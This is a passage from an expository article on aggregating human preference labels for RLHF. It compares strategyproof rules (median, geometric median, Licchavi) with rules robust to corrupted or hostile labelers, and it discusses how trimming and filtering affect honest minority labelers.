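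But the geometric median is not strategyproof. In one dimension, a labeler can pull the result in only two directions, and exaggerating does not change the direction. In two dimensions, moving a report changes the angle of its pull, so a labeler can misreport to bring the result closer to what they want, even though they cannot pull harder.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues show this with three labelers. In a version with coordinates, the two settings are length and formality. Labeler 1's ideal is (0, 0), labeler 3's ideal is (0, 1), and labeler 2 wants enormously long answers, so labeler 2 always pulls almost directly toward greater length. The three equal pulls cancel only when they are 120 degrees apart. When everyone is honest, this happens at (0.29, 0.5), which is 0.58 from labeler 3's ideal. If labeler 3 instead reports (0, 1.5), the pulls cancel at (0.43, 0.75), which is 0.50 from the ideal.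 The lie makes answers slightly longer, which labeler 3 doesn't want, but the improvement in formality more than makes up for it. Honesty leaves the result about 1.15 times as far from labeler 3's ideal as this lie does, and no other lie does better.

### How large can the gain be?

In other cases the factor can be arbitrarily large. To prove this, El-Mhamdi and colleagues put large, equal groups of labelers at (−X, −1), (−X, 1), (X, −1) and (X, 1). When X is large, the labelers disagree widely on the first setting and nearly agree on the second. The opposing groups' pulls cancel out on the first setting, so a single extra labeler can shift it easily. The same small pull moves the result X² times as far along the first setting as along the second.

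A labeler can exploit this difference with a well-chosen lie, but not by reporting honestly. The lie reduces the labeler's distance from the ideal used in the proof by a factor of about (1 + X²)/(2X), which is about 4 for X = 8 and 50 for X = 100.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee on the factor by which lying can shrink the distance between the result and a labeler's ideal, but it does not show that labelers often have much to gain. In the proof, the honest result is already extremely close to the liar's ideal. With V other labelers, the distance is 1/V^1.5, or about 0.00003 for V = 1,000, and dividing that by four or even fifty would hardly motivate anyone to lie. According to the paper, such large factors also require the labeler's ideal to be in a very precise place.

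El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee for large crowds. It assumes that the other labelers' reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. Let Λ be the ratio between how far a small force moves the result in the easiest direction and how far it moves it in the hardest. With high probability, once there are enough labelers, no lie reduces anyone's distance from their ideal by much more than a factor of 1 + SKEW, where

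(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 ≤ SKEW ≤ Λ − 1.

The paper proves that the lower limit is exact in two dimensions, and Kantorovich's inequality, a standard result on matrices, extends this to any number of dimensions. The factor is therefore (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ), which is 1 if the crowd resists equally in every direction (Λ = 1), 1.25 if Λ is 4 and about 5 if Λ is 100. When Λ is 1, the rule becomes strategyproof in the limit of a very large crowd.

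The paper also reports a simulation of 500,000 labelers and two settings, in which 1% of the labelers shared an ideal and lied together. This group gained more as the researchers stretched the distribution of reports in one direction. The best lies move a report toward the settings that divide people most, so if everyone lied this way, the labelers would look even more divided.

### Adjusting the geometric median

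The factors above apply when labelers care equally about every setting. People may care most about the settings that divide them, which would increase the gain. In the example with four groups and X = 8, a labeler who cares three times as much about the divisive setting could gain a factor of about 12 instead of 4.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose the skewed geometric median to counter this. The developer rescales the settings, finds the geometric median of the rescaled reports, then reverses the scaling. With the right scaling, labelers pull less strongly on divisive settings and more strongly on the others. If a labeler cares Y times as much about one setting as another, the aim is to make the result Y² times as hard to move along the first as along the second. When there are many labelers, that labeler then has almost nothing to gain by lying.

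But a scaling that suits one labeler may not suit another who cares about different things. The paper also leaves open whether a suitable scaling always exists and how to compute it. If a developer estimated the scaling from the labelers' reports, the labelers could manipulate that estimate too.

Taking the median of each setting separately removes the incentive to lie, provided that every combination of settings is available and labelers judge results by straight-line distance from their preferred settings. For the two-setting case, El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 1984 theorem that every strategyproof rule that treats labelers alike and responds continuously to their reports is a version of the per-setting median.

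However, the separate medians can produce a result that makes no sense as a whole. Suppose three people are dividing a budget among three projects, and each wants to spend all of it on a different one. The median for every project is zero, so the rule spends nothing, whereas the geometric median gives each project a third.

### Strategyproof rules that one report can ruin

Robustness limits how far a report can move the result. Strategyproofness ensures only that a lie never brings the result closer to what the liar wants, so a lie can still move it any distance away. Self-interested labelers have no reason to tell such a lie, but a saboteur does, and a careless labeler may submit a false report with the same effect by accident.

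A developer might set a content filter as strictly as the strictest labeler asks. In the five-labeler example, this rule takes the highest report, 0.8. The labeler at 0.8 has what they want. The others would prefer a lower setting but cannot get it, because any report up to 0.8 leaves the result unchanged and a higher one raises it. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, notes that taking the lowest report, or the report at any fixed rank, is strategyproof for the same reason. The highest-report rule also resists collusion, since no group can lie in a way that helps one member without hurting another.

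Taking the highest report still fails after one bad report. If the labeler at 0.1 types 100, the setting becomes 100. This rule's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of arbitrary reports that can push the result as far as an attacker likes, is 1/5. Taking the second-highest report raises it to 2/5, and taking the median raises it to 3/5. All three rules are strategyproof, so we can't infer from strategyproofness alone how many bad reports a rule can withstand. The trimmed mean has the same breakdown point as the second-highest report, but it is not strategyproof.

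Moulin showed how all these rules are related. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) describes his proof that every strategyproof rule for a single number that treats labelers alike can be written as the median of the reports and some fixed extra numbers, called phantoms. Five labelers need six phantoms. With three very low phantoms and three very high ones, the result is the ordinary median of the reports. With one very low and five very high, it is the highest report. With all six at 0.5, the result is always 0.5, so the rule is strategyproof and immune to corruption but ignores the labelers. Every choice of phantoms gives a strategyproof rule, but the choice determines how much corruption the rule can withstand.

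Dictatorship is just as fragile if the attacker can choose whom to corrupt. If the labeler at 0.6 is the dictator, nobody can gain by lying, but anyone who takes over that labeler's account controls the setting. If one of the five labelers is corrupted at random, the corruption has no effect four times out of five. If the dictator is instead drawn at random with equal chances, a hostile labeler controls the setting a fifth of the time, whichever labeler is hostile.

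VCG has the same weakness, except that the attacker must pay. In the earlier VCG example, model B won with a total value of 6. Suppose an attacker joins and proposes model C, which is worthless to everyone else. If the attacker claims that C is worth 7, C wins and the attacker pays 6, the value that the others lose. Claiming 7 million would cost the same. VCG therefore charges for the damage without limiting it, so an attacker with enough money can buy any outcome. A party that accidentally adds a few zeros to its bid can do the same harm.

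### Adding robustness to an incentive scheme

Researchers who design incentive schemes sometimes have to deal with saboteurs separately. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) describes strategyproof ways for a planner to poll people in a network, but warns that they are "not necessarily robust to Byzantine agents". In computer science, "Byzantine" participants may behave in any way, even against their own interests. The paper suggests asking other participants to check each reported preference against their own estimate of it, and rejecting the report if many find a large mismatch. It says this check tolerates no noise and makes collusion easier.

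*It Takes Two* (2024) addresses a related problem in paying people to verify blockchain transactions. Its scheme uses peer prediction, so a malicious participant could change what an honest one earns. The paper therefore defines a property under which honest participants would not regret being honest even after learning what the malicious ones did. A strategyproof rule already has this property, because honesty is a best choice whatever the others report. But the property protects only the incentive to be honest, not the result. Under the highest-report rule, a saboteur who reports 100 makes the result useless to all the honest labelers, yet they have no reason to regret their own reports.

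### How researchers describe the difference

Fujisawa and colleagues study robustness and aim for "identical model parameters even under severe label noise". Kleine Buening and colleagues, who study incentives, describe the contrast between their work and research on corrupted RLHF data as "strategic vs. adversarial".

Chen, Podimata and colleagues place strategic errors between random and adversarial ones. They think the adversarial assumption is often too pessimistic, and point out that a developer could get clean data from the start with the right incentives. That is an advantage over repairing bad data, though it does not extend to saboteurs.

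In *Strategyproof Learning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) call strategyproofness "an orthogonal, complementary and equally important property" to protection against Byzantine participants. They argue that strategic users are probably more common than malicious ones, and that research on Byzantine participants usually assumes that the vast majority are honest. That assumption fails if most users act strategically. But a single saboteur may do more harm than many people who exaggerate, so it doesn't follow that incentives matter more.

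The word "robust" can refer to different guarantees. Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, study a rule that takes the median of people's reports and extra copies of an outside estimate, which act like phantoms. They call the rule robust in the sense that it performs tolerably when the outside estimate is wrong. With one choice of its parameter, the total error is at most 1.5 times the minimum if the estimate is right and 9 times the minimum if it is wrong. Neither bound measures the effect of hostile labelers.

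The two properties are also easy to confuse because some rules have both. Chen, Podimata and colleagues study people who each supply one data point for fitting a line and want the line to pass close to their own point. Statisticians had long used "resistant lines", which rely on medians, to limit the effect of outliers. Some of these are strategyproof, even against groups that coordinate their reports. So is the line that minimizes the sum of absolute errors, which extends the median to this problem.

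Small changes to the problem can destroy the match. Taking the report at a fixed rank, such as 40% of the way up, is strategyproof for a single number, but the corresponding method for fitting lines is not. Chen, Podimata and colleagues also prove that any strategyproof rule for fitting lines sometimes has at least twice the squared error of the best line. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) notes that this left a wide gap, because the best guarantee then known for a rule without randomness allowed the error to be n times the minimum, where n is the number of people.

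For a single number, the four simplest rules cover every combination of the two properties:

| | One bad report can ruin the result | One bad report does limited damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Lying can pay** | Mean | Trimmed mean |
| **Lying never pays** | Highest report | Median |

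## Does limiting each person's influence remove the reason to lie?

The trimmed mean rewards lying, but in a large group the reward may be tiny, because limiting a labeler's influence on the result also limits how far they can move it in their own favor. This protection applies to one labeler at a time, however, and the effects of many small lies can add up.

### Little influence means little to gain

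Suppose that replacing one person's whole report changes anyone's utility by at most δ, whatever the others report. (Earlier sections used δ for a probability of failure.) Then nobody can gain more than δ by lying, because switching from an honest report to a lie is one such replacement. The rule is therefore η-strategyproof with η = δ. This result requires no payments and no assumption about the shape of people's preferences, and it covers every kind of lie.

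The idea that limiting each person's influence weakens the reason to lie dates from 2007, when McSherry and Talwar applied differential privacy to the design of incentives in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy hides each person's contribution to a dataset by limiting its effect on the output. A rule is differentially private at level λ if changing one person's report multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most exp(λ). If utilities lie between 0 and 1, lying can raise a person's expected utility by at most exp(λ) − 1, which is about 0.01 when λ is 0.01.

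*Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) describes a general way to build such a rule, called the exponential mechanism. It picks an outcome at random, strongly favoring outcomes with high total ratings. Suppose 100,000 people each rate 100 candidate policies from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.01. If they rate honestly, the chosen policy's average rating has a 95% chance of being within about 0.015 of the best. Tolerating a possible gain of 0.01 from lying therefore avoids the 1/k limit that applies to exactly strategyproof rules without payments.

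The protection weakens gradually as more people collude. Ten people lying together can multiply an outcome's probability by up to exp(10λ), so the bound on each one's gain rises from 0.01 to about 0.11. If thousands collude, the bound is too loose to be useful.

### Does a corruption bound limit the gain?

A corruption-robust guarantee also limits what one labeler can do, so it may provide a δ. Suppose 100 labelers supply equal shares of the data, and 99 are honest. The last one controls 1% of the data. Under a bound that grows as √ε, the policy falls short of the best one by at most √0.01 = 0.1, ignoring constants. If this labeler shares the single true reward that the bound assumes, no policy can serve them better than the best one, so they gain at most 0.1 by lying.

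This is an inference from the corruption bounds. It is weaker than η-strategyproofness because it depends on whether the other labelers are honest. If nine of them also submit false labels, the corrupt share reaches 10% and the √ε bound rises to 0.32.

The inference is also least useful when people's rewards differ, which is when a developer would most want it. People who share the same reward all want the same policy, so a labeler has little reason to lie. When rewards differ, the bound measures losses on a reward that the liar may not share. A policy slightly worse by that measure could be much better for someone who cares intensely about a feature that others barely notice.

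To get a δ that holds when people disagree, the developer has to limit how far one report can move the result itself. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) do this for rules that combine people's scores, using a parameter that limits how much any contributor can change a score.

### A thousand small lies

Suppose 1,000 people share an assistant with one setting, a number from 0 to 1, and the developer sets it to the mean of their reports. 600 people want 0.4 and 400 want 0.9, and each wants the result as close as possible to their ideal. No single report can move the mean by more than 0.001, so δ is 0.001.

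| Who exaggerates | The 600 report | The 400 report | Result | Distance from 0.4 | Distance from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Only the 400 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Only the 600 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Everyone | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of reports from which nobody can gain by changing their own. The 600 have what they want, and the 400 would like a higher setting but are already reporting the maximum. The result has moved by 0.2, 200 times as far as any one person could move it. Yet the δ guarantee holds throughout, because it covers only the difference between one person lying and reporting honestly while everyone else's reports stay fixed.

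Whether the group is worse off depends on how we measure welfare. The average distance from people's ideals falls from 0.24 to 0.20, because the larger group gets its way. The average squared distance, which gives more weight to large distances, rises from 0.06 to 0.10. In either case, the developer ends up with the median, despite having chosen the mean so that the 400 would count.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, prove that this kind of exaggeration is close to inevitable under averaging. Their result covers weighted averages with any number of settings. If everyone has a different ideal, then in every equilibrium where people don't randomize, all but at most one person report something on the boundary of what the rule allows. Anyone who reports a value inside the boundary could still adjust it in any direction, so they must already have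 exactly the result they want. Two people with different ideals can't both be in that position. (The 600 share an ideal, so the example relies on a companion result for a single setting.)

People can approach such an equilibrium without knowing each other's ideals if, under standard conditions, they take turns adjusting their reports to what the others last reported. Li and colleagues also analyze people who report only once and know only how ideals are distributed. With k people of equal weight and ideals spread evenly from 0 to 1, only a fraction 1/k of possible ideals lead to a report other than 0 or 1. For 1,000 people, those are the ideals between 0.4995 and 0.5005. The mean report is then roughly the share of people whose ideals are above the midpoint.

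Adding people to an average reduces what each person can gain by lying, but it makes the best lie larger, because someone with less influence has to exaggerate more to produce the same change.

### Capping the pull on a shared model

The mean limits influence only because reports have to stay between 0 and 1, and within those limits a more extreme report always has more effect. Licchavi, an algorithm that Farhadkhani and colleagues propose in their work on strategyproof learning, uses a different kind of limit. It fits a personal model θ_n to each user's answers and a shared model ρ to the personal models, by minimizing

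Σ_n (misfit between θ_n and user n's answers) + w · Σ_n Σ_i √( s_n² + (θ_n,i − ρ_i)² ).

Here i runs over the settings of the model. The smoothing term s_n equals c/√(1 + number of answers from user n), where the developer chooses c. If the gap between the personal and shared models on some setting is g, the user pulls the shared model with a force of

w · g / √(s_n² + g²),

which never exceeds w. Many earlier methods penalize the squared gap instead, so the pull grows in proportion to g without limit. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, show that one user can then steer the shared model toward a target of their choice with remarkably little false data.

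The smoothing term weakens the pull of users with few answers. With w = 1 and c = 10, a user with a gap of 1 pulls with a force of 0.71 after 99 answers and 0.995 after 9,999. As answers accumulate, the force depends almost entirely on which side of the shared model the user is on, so Licchavi behaves much like a separate median for each setting, and exaggeration stops adding force. A user with few answers can still gain force by exaggerating. At 99 answers, a gap of 0.1 produces a force of only 0.10, so claiming a gap of 1 would increase the pull sevenfold.

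Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that Licchavi is strategyproof for users who give enough answers, up to an error that shrinks as the answers accumulate. The liar may know everyone else's data and fabricate any dataset. The proof needs two conditions:

- Enough honest answers must reveal the user's true model. This holds for logistic regression, the type of model that Bradley–Terry comparisons lead to.
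- The misfit must split into a separate term for each setting, so that evidence about one setting does not depend on the values of the others.

Under these conditions, each setting is a separate one-dimensional problem, and honesty is a best choice for the same reason as when people each report one number and the median is used.

Ordinary preference labels violate the second condition. When two answers differ in both accuracy and brevity, the probability of a label depends on a weighted sum of the two differences, so the misfit does not split into a separate term for each feature. A developer could satisfy the condition by showing only pairs that differ in a single feature, but such pairs are hard to construct for real text.

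Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that no general guarantee is possible for Licchavi without the second condition. For any factor, there are cases with two settings where lying brings the shared model closer to the liar's ideal by that factor. As with the geometric median, this happens because the other users resist change more in some directions than in others, but here those directions must also be misaligned with the settings. For very large crowds, the paper derives a limit on the factor that is at least as good as the geometric median's and sometimes better, but it leaves part of the argument for future work.

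In the paper's experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on tweets from 100 users. Licchavi improved next-word prediction about as much as a squared penalty did. This suggests that the cap reduces accuracy only slightly, but the researchers did not test whether users could gain by lying.

### Do people exaggerate in practice?

*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports an experiment with 120 paid participants. They voted in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Each participant received an assigned ideal division and earned more the closer the group's result came to it. Half of the participants voted under the mean, and the other half under a normalized median, which takes the median for each project and rescales the medians to fit the budget.

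Under the mean, only 6% of votes were honest, and 36% exactly matched the exaggerated equilibrium vote that the researchers had calculated. People also learned quickly. When participants did not know the others' ideals, honesty fell from 21% of votes in the first round to 2% in the fifth. (That figure leaves out a few cases in which honesty was the equilibrium vote.)

The normalized median did better, but only 19% of votes under it were honest. Most of the false votes didn't hurt the people who cast them, since about 60% of all votes were best responses to honest votes from the others. In some groups, one participant could have gained by lying under this rule, but none of them found a lie that worked. The median is still the better rule on this evidence, because participants earned about 18% more per round under it than under the mean.

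Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, add the trimmed mean to the comparison. They first prove that trimming prevents exaggeration only if it removes everything but the median. They look for equilibria in which no group of people can gain by changing their reports together. In any such equilibrium under the mean or a trimmed mean, everyone whose ideal differs from the result reports an extreme.

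For example, if the setting must lie between 0 and 1, the earlier group of five labelers has ideals of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the two lowest report 0 while the two highest report 1. Under the mean, the labeler at 0.4 then reports 0 and gets 0.4. Under the trimmed mean, that labeler reports 0.2 and also gets 0.4. The median gives 0.4 when everyone is honest.

In the experiment, 135 students in groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100. Their votes differed from their assigned ideals by an average of 20.3 under the mean, 19.5 under the trimmed mean and 12.5 under the median. The difference between the mean and the trimmed mean was not statistically significant, and under both rules most votes were at one end of the range. Under the median, the participant whose ideal was in the middle, and whose vote therefore mattered most, was off by only 2.8 on average. For the mean and the trimmed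 mean, the best prediction of a group's result was a weighted average of the equilibrium result (77%) and the result honest votes would have produced (23%).

These experiments show that people notice and act on the incentive to exaggerate when real money is at stake. But each participant had a fifth of the votes, and neither experiment shows how people behave when their share is a thousandth, which is the case a δ guarantee is meant to handle.

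### Can a small cost of lying keep people honest?

A person does best by being honest if the effort, guilt or risk of exposure involved in lying outweighs a gain of δ. Even if judgments are simply averaged, a large enough group might be honest, because δ shrinks as the number of labelers grows while these deterrents need not weaken.

In the example with 1,000 people, one of the 600 moves the result by 0.0004 when they report 0 instead of 0.4. Suppose that person would pay $100 to move the result from 0.6 to 0.4. At that rate, the lie is worth 20 cents. Many people wouldn't bother to lie for 20 cents, but a company that would pay $1 million for the same change gains $2,000 from one false report, and more if it controls several accounts.

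Lying may also take no more effort than telling the truth, since typing 0 is as easy as typing 0.4. With preference labels, a person can exaggerate a taste for short answers by always picking the shorter one, which takes less effort than reading both. People may therefore need a reason to label honestly, and a rule that limits influence provides almost none. As *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) points out, differential privacy makes the gain from telling the truth as small as the gain from lying. Someone who would rather keep their real views private then has a reason to misreport them.

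A developer also can't count on people to be honest whenever honesty doesn't disadvantage them. Theorists call this assumption partial honesty. Puppe and Rollmann found no support for it, since many participants under the median voted falsely when an honest vote would have served them equally well. This is limited evidence about real labelers, because the participants were playing a game with ideals assigned to them and may not have thought of a strategic vote as a lie.

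A developer can instead penalize lying. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that when nobody has much influence, any report is nearly the best choice for the person making it, and a false one can be the best. They propose that the developer usually use a rule that limits each person's influence and picks a good outcome for the group. With a small probability, the developer uses a second rule under which people's reports determine what they personally receive, so lying hurts them.

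The developer could set the assistant to the mean of the 1,000 people's reports with probability 1 − q, and with probability q give each person a private copy set to their own report. Suppose each person's utility falls in proportion to the distance between the assistant's setting and their ideal. Someone who misreports by an amount x then gains at most (1 − q)·x/1,000 in expectation through the mean and loses q·x through the private copy. Honesty is therefore everyone's best choice, whatever the others report, if q is at least 1/1,001.

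This works with so little sacrifice because each person suffers the full effect of their own lie whenever the lottery switches rules. If everyone has to share one setting, the developer could instead pick a random person's report and apply it to all. Each liar would then suffer that effect only when the draw picks them, which happens with probability q/1,000. Honesty would be the best choice only if q were at least one half, so the developer would have to let a randomly chosen person decide for everyone at least half the time.

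## What happens to honest minorities under each guarantee?

A labeler who honestly disagrees with most of the others can count as a source of corruption under the corruption-robustness guarantee, where a label is corrupted if it departs from the one true reward that the learner assumes is behind all the data. Under the incentive-compatibility guarantee, a label is misreported only if it departs from what the labeler really prefers, so honest disagreement never counts as misreporting.

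Mandal and colleagues list "inherent human subjectivity" among the sources of noise in crowdsourced preferences, so an honest dissenter's labels can count as noise. Kleine Buening and colleagues give each labeler their own reward parameter θ, which makes those same labels truthful by definition. The two standards can also conflict over dishonest labels. Suppose some labelers prefer answer B but choose A because the developer pays them for agreeing with their peers. Their labels are misreports, but if A is better under the assumed true reward, a corruption-robust method has nothing to correct.

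### Ninety labelers against ten

Suppose 100 labelers each judge the same pair of answers once, and 90 choose A while 10 choose B. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward gap is ln(90/10), or about 2.2. Under that estimate, each label for A has probability 0.9 and each label for B has probability 0.1.

With ε set to 0.1, the trimming algorithm of Mandal and colleagues discards the ten labels for B because they are the least probable. The remaining 90 are unanimous, and a larger gap always makes unanimous labels more probable, so the estimated gap rises to the model's limit. With 100 features and one-step answers, that limit is 20, at which about one labeler in 485 million would choose B. A smaller ε has a milder effect. At 0.05, the algorithm discards five of the ten and estimates a gap of ln(90/5), or 2.9.

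At least three explanations fit the original labels. All 100 people may share a true gap of 2.2, in which case the ten labels for B are ordinary Bradley–Terry noise. The ten people who chose B may honestly prefer it. Or they may have deliberately mislabeled, and every honest person finds A far better. Only the last explanation justifies what trimming does to the estimate.

A wins the comparison in any case, but the trained model gives answer B less often as the gap grows. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and the usual penalty for moving away from it has a weight of 1, the trained model gives B with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)). The table compares this with two strategyproof rules, assuming those rules know everyone's preferences exactly.

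| Rule | How often B appears with 10 dissenters | With 40 dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 10% | 40% |
| Trimmed fit, ε = 0.1 | almost never | 33% |
| Median | never | never |
| Random dictatorship | 10% | 40% |

The median ignores the ten completely, as trimming does, and treats a minority of 40 worse than trimming does. Random dictatorship gives the ten a tenth of the say, but it lowers average welfare, as Wojtowicz and colleagues measured. The ordinary fit happens to give them the same share here, but without the penalty the model would choose A every time.

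Trimming can also remove all of a larger minority's labels on a narrow subject, because ε is a share of the whole dataset. If 5% of the comparisons concern one religion's customs and a fifth of the labels on them go against the majority view, those minority labels make up 1% of the data. With ε at 0.01, the algorithm could discard all of them if they are the least probable labels in the dataset.

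Neither guarantee protects the ten who prefer B. Strategyproofness ensures that they can't do better by lying, which is also true under a rule that ignores them. A corruption bound measures loss on the reward that the other 90 share, so a policy that always gives A counts as a success, even if the ten prefer B so strongly that it is better on average across all 100 people.

Farhadkhani and colleagues object that erasing outliers in political debates amounts to "silencing minorities' views". Their own method, Licchavi, limits each user's pull, following a principle they call "one person, one unit-force vote". The ten have as much force as any other ten people, but 90 people pull the other way, so the shared model still ends up roughly where the majority wants it.

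### Why disagreement makes robust learning harder

A developer could instead count every honest person's losses, including the dissenters', and treat only dishonest participants as corrupt. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show a drawback of this approach. They study n machines that train a model together, f of which behave arbitrarily. The goal is to minimize the average loss of the honest machines.

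Their proof relies on a situation much like the 90-to-10 split. Suppose an assistant has one setting, and of 100 people, ten report an ideal of 1 and 90 report 0. Each person's loss is half the squared distance between the setting and their ideal. The developer knows that ten of the 100 are hostile, but not which ten.

If the hostile people are the ten at 1, the best setting for everyone else is 0. If they are instead ten of the 90 at 0, the honest group has ten people at 1 and 80 at 0, and its best setting is 0.11. The reports are identical in both cases, so the safest choice is halfway between, at 0.056. This leaves the honest group with an average loss 0.0015 above its minimum in either case. More data from the same people would not reduce this excess loss.

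The general result is that no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below

(1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)·f) · G².

μ is the minimum curvature of the honest group's average loss. G and B describe how much honest participants disagree: the average squared difference between one honest participant's loss gradient and the honest average gradient must be at most G² plus B² times the squared size of that average. In the example, μ is 1, B is 0 and G² is 0.099, so the formula gives 0.0015. If the ten people's ideal were 2 instead of 1, the minimum excess loss would be four times as large.

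Disagreement alone does not cause this loss, since the formula gives zero when f is zero. But disagreement makes attackers harder to identify, because an honest dissenter and a hostile participant can submit the same report. A large B also lowers the fraction of attackers that any method can withstand. Allouah and colleagues prove that no guarantee is possible once the hostile fraction reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is one half when B is 0, a quarter when B² is 2 and a tenth when B² is 8.

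Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, keep the assumption of one ideal judge and count honest differences in taste as departures from it. In their setup, M sources label each of K comparisons. The sum of the differences between any source's choice probabilities and the ideal judge's is at most ω. In the worst case, every algorithm has a total loss of at least the order of

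max( √(K/M), ω ).

Suppose 100 labelers judge 10,000 comparisons, and their choice probabilities differ from the ideal by 5 percentage points on average. Ignoring constants, √(K/M) is 10 and ω is 500. With 10,000 labelers, √(K/M) would fall to 1, but ω would still be 500. This is a worst case, since tastes that differ from the ideal in opposite directions partly cancel out. But if most labelers lean the same way, adding more people like them doesn't help.

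### What are the labelers there to do?

Whether a developer should treat dissent as error depends on why it asked people for their judgments. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labelers. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority over the choice, as representatives of the public. The examples in the table below are Coyne's, and the last column is an inference from Coyne's account.

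| Role | Example | What ten dissenters in 100 may be | Guarantee that suits the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designer | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Wrong about what the designer wants | Corruption-robust |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Wrong, or better informed | Corruption-robust, if most labelers are competent |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Part of the answer | Corruption-robust, but without trimming |
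| Authority over a choice | Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | People with a right to a say | Incentive-compatible |

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when choosing labelers they favored those who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. The single true reward in the corruption theorems fairly describes this goal. The developers can also label a sample of comparisons themselves to estimate ε, which they could not do from the labelers' data alone.

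Questions of fact also have one right answer, but the majority may not know it. If the ten dissenters on a drug dose are the only pharmacists among the labelers, trimming removes the best labels in the dataset. On such questions, Coyne recommends choosing labelers for their expertise. On questions about who might be harmed, Coyne argues for a wide range of labelers, because outsiders often fail to anticipate harms that the people affected would recognize.

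When a developer wants to know what a community thinks, the 90-to-10 split is the result to report. Trimming would make the community look unanimous. The plain percentage is fairly robust without it, because each of the 100 people can change it by only one point. If at most five labels are false, the honest figure for B is between 5% and 15%.

When labelers have authority, there is no external truth for their labels to contradict. A label can still be wrong if the labeler misreports their preference, clicks carelessly or loses control of their account. An incentive guarantee suits this role because it stops people from gaining extra influence by exaggerating. But removing people for disagreeing undermines the representativeness that gave the group its authority.

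That still leaves open how to combine the votes. Coyne treats majority rule as the usual starting point, and notes that it is easier to justify when people vote on many issues and can expect to win some. Ten people who lose every vote have a better case for random dictatorship, or for another rule that gives them a share of the outcomes.

Many datasets mix these roles. InstructGPT's labelers were told to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that labelers can't tell from these instructions whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. No single value of ε makes sense for labels collected this way, because some of the disagreement is error and some is not. Coyne proposes collecting and processing labels separately for each quality the developer wants.

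### Do filters remove spammers or dissenters?

Many developers also remove labelers entirely if their answers look unreliable. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common ways of choosing whom to remove on two datasets. One contained harm ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 123 people, and the other contained 207 crowdworkers' answers to 16 questions about their work. Earlier quality checks had identified 15% of the people in the first dataset and 19% in the second as spammers.

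The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. They did best when they removed fewer than 5% of labelers. Beyond that, the average label moved away from the average among genuine labelers. So even a developer who knew that 15% were spammers would have done harm by removing the 15% with the lowest scores.

Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly rather than random ones. This is a serious problem for filters based on agreement. In the 90-to-10 example, a spammer who always clicks A agrees with almost everyone, while an honest person who prefers B looks unreliable. Fleisig and colleagues found only two suitable datasets and did not test the trimmed-likelihood algorithm, and the earlier checks may have misclassified some people. The trimmed-likelihood algorithm has the same weakness because it ranks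 labels by how well they fit the overall pattern.

A model that allows for group differences can do better. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes one that estimates separate answers for majority and minority groups of labelers. In simulations, accuracy for the minority fell by an average of only 4.22% as spam rose from 0% to 25%. But some items had too few minority labelers for the model to distinguish disagreement from spam.

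Ghafouri and colleagues tested a filter that ignores whether people agree with each other. They compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much those ratings varied across random sets of prompts. They then split the labelers at the median of this comparison and simulated majority votes among five people at a time. As noted earlier, removing the inconsistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

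The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on a 100-point scale, which is why removing the other half changed so many verdicts. A filter can therefore shift the result toward one side even if it doesn't select people by which side they are on. These changes don't show that the new verdicts are better. Keeping only the less consistent half also reversed some verdicts, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Their consistency measure may also penalize careful people. Someone who rates one privacy prompt at 20 and another at 90 because the second is much worse will look less consistent than someone who rates both at 80.

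We also can't infer the effect of trimming from the 18.6% figure, because trimming discards labels that don't fit the pooled model, whereas this filter removes people whose own ratings vary too much. Trimming would discard labels from a consistent dissenter who passes the filter, and it might keep most labels from an erratic labeler who fails the filter but usually sides with the majority. On a single pair like the one in the 90-to-10 example, trimming can't reverse the majority, because it discards the minority's labels first.

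### Labels that express no preference

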